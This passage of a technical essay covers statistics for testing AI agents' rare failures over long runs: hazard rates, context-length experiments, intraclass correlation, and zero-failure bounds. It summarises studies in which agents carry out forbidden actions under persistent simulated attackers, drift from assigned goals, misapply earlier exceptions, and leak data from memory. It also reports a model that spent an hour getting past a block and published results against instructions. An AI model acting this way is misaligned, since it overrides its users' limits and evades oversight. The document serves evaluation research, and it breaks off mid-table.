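### What METR's repeated runs show

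METR ran most of its tasks several times with each model, so Zhao could apply the method to METR's two public data releases. One contains 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, the other contains 228 tasks and 24,008 runs, and the two overlap considerably. Zhao estimated 1/k, which is above 1 when the hazard falls and below 1 when it rises.

In more than 600 combinations of model and method, no 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1, so the data contain no clear sign of a falling hazard. A falling hazard is still possible, because many intervals included 1. There was some evidence that the hazard rises for the strongest models. In the release with 170 tasks, the intervals of all five models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes were below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times.

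The release with 228 tasks gave less stable results. Nine of its ten strongest models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all pairs of runs. None did when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people, or only the tasks whose human times METR had estimated. The smaller sets of tasks may have made the intervals too wide, or combining the two kinds of task may have created the result. Zhao could not identify the cause.

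All of these figures depend on several assumptions. Two runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed. If they share a faulty server, they will succeed or fail together more often than difficulty alone would explain, and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao looked for such extra agreement among runs from the same batch and found none, but in simulations the check detected a modest amount of it only 5% to 13% of the time. The spread of difficulty must also be the same for short and long tasks, and the number of times METR ran a task must not depend on difficulty in a way that skews the comparison. Zhao also does not correct the intervals for multiple comparisons, though there are many of them.

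Reading k as a description of the hazard within a task depends most on the assumption that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed one task at two lengths, so its data cannot test this. Without the assumption, a k above 1 may mean only that tasks become difficult for agents faster than they become long for people. Ord's falling hazard thus lacks the support it seemed to have, and the evidence for a rising hazard still depends on this assumption.

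METR's data are only indirect evidence about dispositional failures, because they measure skill and because they record only whether each run succeeded at the end. Testers looking for an unapproved order can see from the log at which step the agent sent it, so they can estimate the hazard directly instead of inferring it from pairs of outcomes. They still need to run each scenario repeatedly because, as Zhao explains, pooling different scenarios will make the hazard appear to fall.

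### Long runs and hard tasks

A simpler approach is to check whether long runs fail more often than short ones. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) did this for three coding agents in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* and found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones. One might take this as evidence that agents get worse as a run goes on.

Failed runs can be longer than successful ones overall but shorter when the task is held fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks and failed more often on them. The researchers then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Successful runs averaged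 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

This does not show that longer runs make agents more reliable. The second comparison holds the task fixed but varies the agent, and better agents may take more steps because they read more code before editing and test their changes. The study has only one run per agent-task pair, so it cannot compare a long and a short run by the same agent on the same task.

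Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because how a run goes partly determines its length. An agent that has made a mistake may spend 50 steps trying to repair it, or declare success at once and finish early. If the headquarters found more unapproved orders in its long episodes, the cause might be the length itself, the complexity of operations that take longer, or an early refusal that led the agent to look for a way around it. Testers cannot separate these explanations well using records of ordinary runs. They would have to set the length themselves and keep the task the same.

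## Experiments that vary the length of the context

Testers can measure the effect of a long history by keeping the request the same and changing only what comes before it. At the headquarters, they might give the agent the same unsigned order many times, after 5 steps of other work in some runs and after 35 in others. If the agent sends the order more often after 35 steps, the extra steps raised the risk, because nothing else differed.

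Each run ends with one outcome at one chosen request, so these experiments measure the rate of failure given an opportunity at a particular depth, not the rate per episode. The testers set the length of the context, whereas in ordinary records it depends on the difficulty of the task and the agent's own choices. But the testers also have to decide what the context contains, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

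### Filler text

The simplest way to lengthen the context is to add text unrelated to the request. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail*, using AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents with simulated tools, in areas such as fraud and disinformation. They chose the easiest version of its 44 tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that lack of skill would matter less. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of padding. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or a list of other tasks to ignore. Each condition was run on four models with at least three random seeds.

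The effect of padding on refusals differed by model. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 random tokens of padding. Grok 4 Fast, an xAI model, refused about 80% without padding and fewer as the padding grew. The size of the drop is unclear, because its refusal rate at 200,000 tokens is given as about 10% in the abstract and as half the starting rate in the main text. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length, and DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the padding approached the model's context limit.

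Fewer refusals did not mean more harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless versions of the tasks, so it could hardly have completed the harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its extra refusals. A refusal rate at a given length is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate on harmless tasks at the same length. Some runs counted as refusals even though the agent had made tool calls before refusing, and for Grok 4 Fast these late refusals made up a growing share as the padding got longer.

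Padding reduced performance more when it came after the task than when it came before. In most agent runs the history precedes the latest request, so padding before the task is the more realistic condition. Neither is very realistic, because an agent's history consists of tool outputs and its own earlier decisions. The experiment shows that length alone can disturb a model's behaviour, but not in which direction a real history would change it.

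### A user who keeps pushing

Each additional turn with a hostile user lengthens the context and is another attempt to make the agent fail. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as agents with tools in 35 scenarios, such as an office assistant with access to confidential files. A language model played a user who wanted a forbidden action and used one of 22 kinds of attack. The unit of analysis was the whole conversation, which counted as unsafe if the agent carried out or enabled the forbidden action. The researchers ran the same combinations of scenario and attack capped at one, four and eight turns, and at full length, which averaged 14.7 turns.

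| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Full length, user cannot see replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 37% |

A single-turn test would have put Haiku's unsafe rate at less than a third of its rate in full conversations and found no failures by Opus 4.6.

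A rise like this need not mean that a long conversation weakens the agent. If Haiku had an independent 12% chance of failing at every turn, 40% of conversations would be unsafe after four turns and 64% after eight. The measured rates were 24% and 33%. All eight models with a one-turn rate of at least 2% failed less often than the same calculation predicts. For the other five, rounding to whole percentages makes the comparison too coarse to be very useful.

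The shortfall doesn't show that later turns are safer either, because pooling combinations with different levels of risk makes the risk per turn seem to fall. Haiku's figures are compatible with a risk that rises, falls or stays the same within each combination.

The combinations do differ a great deal in how dangerous they are. The researchers ran each one up to ten times from a fresh start. For Haiku, 42% of combinations produced an unsafe outcome in a single run, and 75% did so at least once in ten runs. If all combinations had been equally dangerous, the second figure would have been 99.6%. The runs shared no history, so only differences between combinations can explain the gap.

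### The effect of a user who adapts

The last column of the table comes from a control in which the simulated user kept sending messages but could not see the agent's replies, so it could not adapt after a refusal. Haiku's unsafe rate was 25% against this user and 41% against the one who could read its replies. Opus 4.6's rates were 1% and 4%. Across the 13 models, adapting to the replies multiplied the unsafe rate by 1.6 to 4.

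Asif and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling does not fully explain the extra risk of long interactions. The control supports this in that the content of the messages matters as well as their number. It doesn't show that the earlier conversation made the agent more compliant, because the two users sent different messages. To test that, the researchers would also have to send each of the adaptive user's messages to a fresh copy of the agent and see whether it failed less often.

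The turn budgets also changed the attack. The instructions for the simulated user stated the current turn and the maximum, and many attacks began with legitimate requests. In a set of 16 unsafe conversations whose timing the researchers plotted, no failure came before turn 5, and half came by turn 11. Yet Haiku failed in 12% of one-turn conversations. The simulated user presumably made its harmful request sooner when it had only one turn, so a one-turn test is not equivalent to the first turn of a long conversation.

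Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The researchers describe more than 2,500 conversations, with over 500 in each of five outcome categories. One category is runs that ended in a technical fault, but these make up at most 5% of any model's results. The two descriptions cannot refer to the same runs, so it is unclear how many conversations each percentage is based on. GPT-5.6 Sol is also reported to have first refused and later carried out 4% of attacks, but to have carried out only 2% in total. Haiku's rise from 12% to 41% is probably too large for such problems to explain, but the difference between 1% and 4% for Opus 4.6 may not be.

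### The agent's own earlier actions

Most of the context in a long task comes from the agent's own work. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied "goal drift", in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. The agent managed a simulated share portfolio with the goal of minimising carbon emissions. The researchers instructed it to pursue profit first and return to emissions once the fund reached a certain size. They varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 steps and always scored the ten steps that followed. They tested four models, now old, with 20 random seeds for each condition.

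Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent's investments depart from those of a run without a profit phase. It gives the average degree of drift, so a score of 0.2 does not mean that 20% of runs failed.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. It drifted only by failing to sell its old shares, and never bought the wrong ones in 240 runs.

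To test whether length itself caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case. They then restored the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were imitating the pattern of earlier responses. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also cannot use its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score even though its behavior reflects a breakdown more than a preference for profit.

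Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using ten seeds for most conditions. The agents now had to maximise profit while messages pressed them to care about emissions. Over 30 steps, the newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

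So 30 steps of clean history had little effect on these models, while 30 steps of another agent's mistakes had a large effect on some of them. In a mission where several agents hand work to each other, testers who only let an agent continue its own clean work would not see how it behaves after taking over from one that has already made mistakes.

Longer contexts may make inherited drift worse. In a version where the agent had to switch goals partway through, GPT-4o mini ran for 16 or 32 steps before the switch and ten steps after it, and another model then took over. With 16 steps before the switch, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps, but with 32 steps only GPT-5.1 did. The 16-step results come from five runs per model, so this is weak evidence.

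All the models in the 30-step takeover experiment continued the same run by GPT-4o mini. The ten seeds therefore measure how a model responds to that one history, and a different history might have produced more or less drift. The results also changed in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first. Most models recovered from the weaker model's history in that setting, and in the simpler takeover test only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift. Some of the drift may not be dispositional, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

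### Correct decisions that lead to violations

An agent's history can raise the risk of failure even when it contains no mistakes. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the length fixed and changed one earlier request. They gave 13 small open models queues of ten requests, such as deleting old files. The seventh request was restricted, for instance because a legal hold forbade deleting the file. The third involved either an ordinary file or a look-alike, a file whose hold the legal department had lifted, so deleting it was correct. The unit was one pass through the queue, and the agent failed if it carried out the restricted request.

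The most affected model, Nemotron-3.5, failed in 84 of 1,536 runs (5.5%) after an ordinary file and in 813 of 1,536 (53%) after a look-alike. Qwen3.5-4B failed in 2 of 192 and 58 of 192 runs, respectively. All 13 models failed more often after the look-alike, although the least affected model failed in only 4 of 1,536 runs after the look-alike, compared with 0 of 1,536 after the ordinary file.

Tian and colleagues then edited the histories so that the agent had skipped the look-alike, and it became more likely to skip the restricted item as well. Writing each item's status next to it removed most of the effect. The agents seem to repeat what they did with the similar item without checking whether the same permission applies. Most of the models that the researchers asked to judge the forbidden request called it "allowed", so they had misjudged it rather than knowingly broken the rule. The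 failure was still avoidable, since the same models usually handled the same item correctly after an ordinary file.

The researchers also lengthened the queues. The table shows how many percentage points the look-alike added to the failure rate.

| Model | 10 items | 20 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 47.5 | 58.9 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.2 | – | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9 | 23.4 | 26.6 |
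| Qwen3.6-35B | 9.4 | 24.5 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 9.4 | 16.1 | 14.6 |

The 95% intervals for the shortest and longest queues are clearly apart only for Qwen3.6-35B. For the other models, one look-alike mattered much more than the number of items around it. In a separate test, adding three more look-alikes to the first raised the failure rate only a little further.

At the headquarters, an agent might correctly send an order unsigned because an officer had granted an exception, and later send a similar order unsigned when no exception had been granted. Test episodes filled with routine work would miss this failure, even though they would be long enough to reveal it, because they would contain no exception for the agent to misapply.

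### The same request ten times

If an agent refuses a system's request, the system can ask again. Tian and colleagues measured this risk by sending the same restricted request ten times, each in a fresh session with the same kind of queue. The chance that Qwen3.5-4B complied at least once was 7% without the look-alike and 45% with it. For Nemotron-3.5, the chances were 18% and 75%.

Compounding an average rate would have overstated this risk, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-4B failed 30% of the time after a look-alike. Compounding that rate over ten requests gives 97%, more than twice the measured 45%. The 97% would be about right for ten different requests, each sent once, because their outcomes would be nearly independent.

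These queues were all artificial, and the agents ran with step-by-step reasoning off. Nemotron-3.5's risk over ten requests after a look-alike was 75% with reasoning off and 42% with it on. Two language models, not people, checked which items were restricted. The effect also appeared in some tests outside the researchers' environment, including one on a public benchmark for customer service agents, but its size varied with the model and how it was run.

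### Memory from earlier tasks

Some agents keep notes or records between tasks, so the context of one episode can depend on hundreds of earlier ones. The effect of this accumulation is hard to measure because the tasks may change over the same period. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Remembering More, Risking More* with an email assistant that worked through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, dating from the period before the company's collapse. The assistant's violations rose steadily, but so did those of a version without memory, because the emails were becoming more frequent and their subjects more sensitive.

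They separated the two effects by taking snapshots of the memory:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first part of the message stream, so that its memory fills up.
2. Freeze the memory and give the agent a fixed set of test requests, none of which it can store.
3. Give the same requests to the same model without memory.
4. Repeat with a longer part of the stream.

The test requests never change, so a rising failure rate cannot come from harder requests. The researchers counted a failure as caused by memory if the response was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. For example, an assistant in a medical practice might answer one diabetic patient's question with details from another's records.

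The study tested eight memory designs on two artificial streams of about 4,000 messages and on Enron mailboxes, with 40 requests at every 200th message. On the artificial streams, the failure rate rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that search widely through old material. It stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, for a design that keeps only recent messages. Shuffling the messages before replaying them changed some of the curves, but most of the upward trends remained, so the content the agent had stored mattered more than the order in which it arrived.

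The researchers chose requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run, so these percentages don't estimate how often such assistants fail in use. Randomly chosen requests gave the same trend at lower rates.

The judge also produced many false positives. A human check of 855 pairs of responses found that 80 of the 161 failures the judge attributed to memory were not caused by it, although the judge missed none that were. Even so, the human check found 177 unsafe responses with memory and 83 without, which is good evidence that memory does harm. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors raise the rate equally at every length and so cannot create the trend. This is less certain, because in some errors the judge mistook a person's own records for someone else's, and a larger memory contains more records to confuse. Checking the judge's accuracy separately at each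 length would settle the question.

In a second experiment, agents did 20 software tasks with between 0 and 20,000 tokens of routine notes in memory, and a program rather than a judge checked whether they had exposed planted passwords. The exposure rate rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. With 20 tasks, each one changes the rate by five percentage points, so the exact shape of the curves means little.

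The headquarters could use the same method within a mission. The testers would save the agent's memory after each of the first four episodes and present the agent with the same unsigned order from each saved state. If the agent sent the order more often from the later states, a mission rate calculated from fresh episodes would be too low, however many episodes the testers ran.

### OpenAI's long-running model

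OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one incident, the model published a result outside the company although its user had told it to report only internally. It spent about an hour trying to get past the restriction that blocked it, whereas earlier models had given up. In another incident, it took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

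OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should reflect "the distribution and horizon length of trajectories during real deployment". It turned the observed failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole run and restored limited access.

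The account does not count sessions or incidents, so it gives no failure rate. It also does not separate the effect of length from the effect of a more capable and persistent model. The incident that took an hour suggests that both mattered. A 30-minute test of the new model would have recorded no failure, and a much longer test of the earlier models would also have recorded none, because those models stopped trying. An evaluation long enough for one model may therefore be too short for its successor, even if the tasks stay the same.

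## Failures that cluster within episodes and scenarios

Extra steps in a test episode add less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. The agent reads its own history at every step, so an agent that has already sent one unapproved order may well send another. Repeated runs of one scenario also add less evidence than independent tests would. Each run starts afresh and cannot affect the others, but all of them share the scenario's tools, wording and temptations. If a scenario contains no temptation, fifty clean runs provide little more evidence than one.

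Statisticians call the mistake of counting such observations as independent trials *pseudoreplication*. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values, credit the ecologist Hurlbert with formalising it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which testers rerun a benchmark with so little randomness that every rerun produces the same answers. The reruns add no information, but if a significance test counts them as new data, testers can make a difference between two models look as certain as they like by rerunning the benchmark enough times.

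The error is still large when the runs do vary. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping them by task gave 7.3 points, 2.93 times as large. By their figures, even unlimited runs of each task would have reduced the standard error only to about 7.1 points, because most of the uncertainty came from which 20 tasks were sampled.

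Milletarì and Kundu point out that this depends on the claim. If testers only want to know how an agent does on those 20 tasks, more runs can make the answer as precise as they like. But the headquarters' real missions will not repeat its test scenarios, so the scenarios are a sample too.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within one group are. For outcomes that are either a failure or not, with an average failure rate of p,

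ρ = (chance that two members of a group both fail − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if members of a group fail together no more often than unrelated trials, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. In the earlier mixture of dangerous and safe scenarios, a single run failed 8.7% of the time and two runs of the same scenario both failed 7.6% of the time, so ρ is 0.86.

If every group has m members, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor called the *design effect*:

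design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The *effective sample size* is the number of observations divided by the design effect. With ten runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.86, the design effect is 8.7, so ten runs of one scenario are equivalent to about 1.15 independent runs. Adding more runs can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.2. Readers can do this calculation only if the testers report how they grouped the runs, which is one reason Kaur advises publishing the trial unit.

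Testers don't need to estimate ρ to correct a standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists developed:

clustered SE = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄) × (s_j − s̄) ]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of scores and s̄ is their average. The sum covers every pair of different scores from the same cluster, counted in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to be above or below the average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

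In the earlier log, the ten 100-turn episodes had ten failing turns, five in each of two episodes, for a rate of 1% per turn. The ordinary standard error is 0.31 points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.6%. The clustered standard error is 0.63 points, which widens the interval to −0.2% to 2.2%. The formula gives an impossible negative lower bound because only two clusters contain any failures.

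The formula works well on larger datasets. Miller applied it to Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of 9.3. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The method is still in use, and Didenko and colleagues cite Miller's advice against pooling repeated answers as part of a consensus across several fields.

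### Why the design effect is a rough guide for rare failures

The design effect describes the variance of an average, but testers who saw no failures want to know how likely a bad agent was to produce that record. Suppose the headquarters runs 1,500 episodes of 40 steps with an agent that fails on average at one step in 20,000. The expected number of failures in the 60,000 steps is three, however the failures cluster. If the steps are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is 5%.

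Now suppose that ρ is 0.05 for steps in the same episode. For rare failures, ρ is almost exactly the chance that one step fails given that another step in its episode did, so even at this small value a failure at one step makes a failure at any other step in that episode about 1,000 times as likely as average. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, which reduces the effective sample size to about 20,300 steps. The chance of a clean test would then be 36%.

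That figure is too high under the usual model of clustered failures, the *beta-binomial*. In this model each episode has its own failure rate per step, drawn from a beta distribution with average p, and the steps within the episode are otherwise independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, describe the spread of these rates with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. After j clean steps, the hazard at the next step is

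p × s / (s + j)

The calculation for the headquarters then has five steps:

1. With ρ = 0.05, s = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.
2. The hazard is 0.00005 at the first step and 0.00005 × 19/58, or about 0.000016, at the 40th. It falls for the same reason as in the earlier mixture of scenarios.
3. The hazards are so small that testers can add them up. The total is 0.00005 × 19 × (1/19 + 1/20 + … + 1/58) = 0.00095 × 1.151 = 0.00109, so about 0.11% of episodes contain a failure. With independent steps it would be 0.20%.
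4. The average episode contains 40 × 0.00005 = 0.002 failures. Failing episodes therefore contain 0.002 / 0.00109, or about 1.8, failures each.
5. The chance that all 1,500 episodes are clean is (1 − 0.00109)^1,500, or about 19%.

The design effect gave 36% because it averages over failures instead of episodes. The episode containing a randomly chosen failure has 2.95 failures on average, that one plus 39 × 0.05 others. An episode with six failures counts six times in this average. The chance of a clean test depends on the average that counts each failing episode once, which is 1.8 failures, so the three expected failures fall in about 1.6 episodes.

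The average failure rate per step and ρ do not together determine how many episodes fail. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 has a 5% chance of failure at every step and the rest have none. The average rate per step and ρ are the same as before, but now 0.087% of episodes fail and the chance of a clean test is 27%. The beta-binomial also assumes the same correlation between any two steps, whether they are adjacent or 30 steps apart, so it cannot describe an agent that fails in bursts.

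Clustering within episodes weakens the headquarters' test less than the 19% suggests. If the five episodes of a mission are independent, the agent in the beta-binomial example fails in 0.55% of missions, so it should pass more often than an agent that fails in 1%. After a test with no failures, the upper bound per step is 0.009% under the beta-binomial model instead of 0.005%. The upper bound per episode is 0.20% however failures cluster within episodes, because it counts each episode once. Testers who need a rate per episode or per mission can avoid the problem by not counting steps.

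### How strongly outcomes cluster in practice

Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, studied how often AI search tools name a particular person when a buyer asks, for example, who the best estate agent in Warsaw is. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, for 2,400 answers. The intraclass correlation ρ among the 20 answers to each prompt was 0.258. This gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9, so the 2,400 answers provide about as much information as 407 independent ones.

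In nine pairs of matched prompts from Żatuchin's study, the models named a person in 36.7% of answers to the English version and 15.6% of answers to the translation. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 times in a million. After Żatuchin corrected for clustering, that probability rose to about 7 in 100.

Naming an estate agent is not a failure, and it happened in a quarter of answers. The figure of 0.258 also pools four models whose rates ranged from 9% for Gemini to 38% for Grok, which probably makes answers to the same prompt look less alike than repeated answers from one model would. Asif and colleagues' experiment with hostile users gives a rough estimate of ρ for a dispositional failure, about 0.5. With that value, a beta-binomial model reproduces Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rates of 42% for one run and 75% for at least one failure in ten runs.

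The turns of a conversation can be even more alike, depending on what the testers measure. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) looked for measures associated with manipulative behaviour in 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations. The correlation between consecutive turns was 0.06 for a measure of how much the text had changed since the last turn and 0.93 for running totals. For the running totals, the 11,639 pairs were equivalent to about 435 independent ones. Of 81 associations that looked significant when Schessl pooled the turns, 34 (42%) were no longer significant after correction.

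The 42% is uncertain because Schessl also reports rates of 14% and 33% for the two groups that together make up all the measures, and no average of the two can exceed 33%. Schessl's correction also treats the conversations as independent, though they came from only five people, so it may still overstate the evidence if one person's conversations resemble each other.

Judges' verdicts cluster as well. Zhang and Martinez had seven open models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three different prompts. On the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts on one answer carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. A judge that misjudges a transcript will usually misjudge it again. Zhang and Martinez also estimated the judges' error rates without human labels. With a model that assumed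 independent verdicts, the 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the true value in all 42 settings they tested. On the balanced part of the data, a beta-binomial version raised the intervals' coverage to 90%.

For agents, the best evidence comes from METR's repeated runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, grouped these runs by model and task and counted the groups in which every run succeeded or every run failed. They found that 83% of groups were unanimous in this way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the model and the time a person needs for the task.

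Runs on the same task can agree without influencing each other, since tasks that take people equally long can differ in how hard they are for a model. Nguyen and Fithian also add a beta-binomial correlation between runs by the same model on the same task, to account for particular tasks being easy for particular models. This gives less weight to model-task pairs with many runs, since those runs repeat much of the same information. Zhao used the same agreement between runs to test whether the hazard rises within a task.

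### The chance that several runs all succeed

Agent benchmarks often report pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, introduced the measure in 2024. A task with success rate p has a pass^k of p^k, and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Milletarì and Kundu estimate a task's pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k runs, drawn from those performed, that contain only successes. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, this gives a pass^3 of 47%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

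Averaged over tasks, pass^k also reveals clustering. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, its success rate and pass^3 are both 50%. If it succeeds half of the time on every task, its success rate is still 50%, but its pass^3 is 12.5%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a hidden condition shared by runs, such as a task's difficulty, can only raise pass^k above p^k, where p is the average success rate. It recommends using this gap to test for hidden correlation between runs. With k = 2, dividing the gap by p × (1 − p) gives exactly ρ.

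In one analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one success. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be roughly 5 to 9 times shorter, because a 50% chance of four successes in a row would require an 84% success rate on each run, and agents' 80% horizons are usually 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

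The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on luck. Comparing the two can also show how much tasks differ in difficulty. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) runs agents three times on each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass^3 of 31% and a pass@3 of 54%. If the tasks had all been equally hard, a pass^3 of 31% would imply a pass@3 of about 97%. On another group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal, so every task had either three successes or three failures, and the second and third runs did not change the estimated average.

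For dispositional failures, a run passes if the failure does not occur in it. If two agents have the same failure rate per run, the one with the higher pass^k has its failures concentrated in fewer scenarios. A team that repeats one operation would then either see no failures or see them repeatedly.

### Remedies when some runs fail

The simplest remedy is to calculate a failure rate for each scenario, average those rates, and base the standard error on how much they vary. Miller recommends this for repeated runs, as do Milletarì and Kundu. Averaging gives a rate from 5 runs the same weight as one from 500, which matters if the testers ran some scenarios far more often than others.

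A *cluster bootstrap* keeps the individual runs but resamples whole groups. Testers draw as many scenarios as they have, at random and with replacement, recalculate the failure rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Żatuchin resampled whole prompts 10,000 times and found that resampling single answers instead made the intervals about a third too narrow.

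A third option is a *mixed model*, a regression in which each scenario has its own baseline risk. It can separate the effects of several factors, such as the model tested, the language and the scenario. But testers must assume how the baseline risks are distributed across scenarios, and with few scenarios they can do little to check that assumption.

All these methods work poorly with few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses simulations to compare intervals for text classifiers when each person in the data had written several texts. The standard formulas were accurate only with both the effective sample size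 and wider margins that reflect the number of people. A bootstrap that resampled people and then texts within each person did better than the cluster bootstrap when people had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when they had written only a few.

Different corrections for clustering can also give conflicting results on the same data. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports an experiment with 360 runs on 36 facts, with a ρ of 0.077 and a design effect of 1.69. For one comparison, the interval based on the design effect included zero and the interval from the cluster bootstrap did not. The paper favors the bootstrap because it simulates the statistic itself, whereas the design effect only scales a variance. This argument is fair in general, but with 36 clusters the bootstrap interval can also be too narrow, so treating the result as borderline seems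 safer.

### Remedies when no run fails

None of the three methods works when a test finds no failures. Every scenario then has the same failure rate, zero, so the standard error is zero. Every bootstrap sample also contains no failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a zero standard error of this kind does not show that the true rate is zero. In a mixed model, the estimated risk keeps falling until the software stops fitting.

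One of Żatuchin's measures counted only names on a prepared list. It found none in 600 Polish answers, and the regressions broke down, so Żatuchin used an exact bound and the rule of three instead. If the 600 answers were independent, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.5%. But they came from 30 prompts, and counting each prompt once raises the exact bound to 9.5%. Correcting for clustering does not account for failures that the measure misses. A second method that did not use the list found names in 31% of the same answers, so the true rate of naming people was higher than either bound.

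Anglin proposes adding a few invented observations, half successes and half failures, before running a bootstrap. With 1,500 clean episodes, adding one clean and one failing episode gives an upper limit of about 3/1,502, or 0.20%. If the episodes came from 30 scenarios and the testers instead add one clean and one failing scenario, the limit is about 3/32, or 9.4%. These bounds are nearly the same as before, and which one the testers get still depends on the unit they choose.

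The beta-binomial model can give estimates between them if the testers assume a value for ρ. The table covers 1,500 episodes without a failure, from 50 runs of each of 30 scenarios. The last column shows how often an agent that fails in 0.20% of episodes, about the most the headquarters can allow, would pass such a test.

| ρ between runs of one scenario | 95% upper bound per episode | Chance that an agent at the limit has a clean test |
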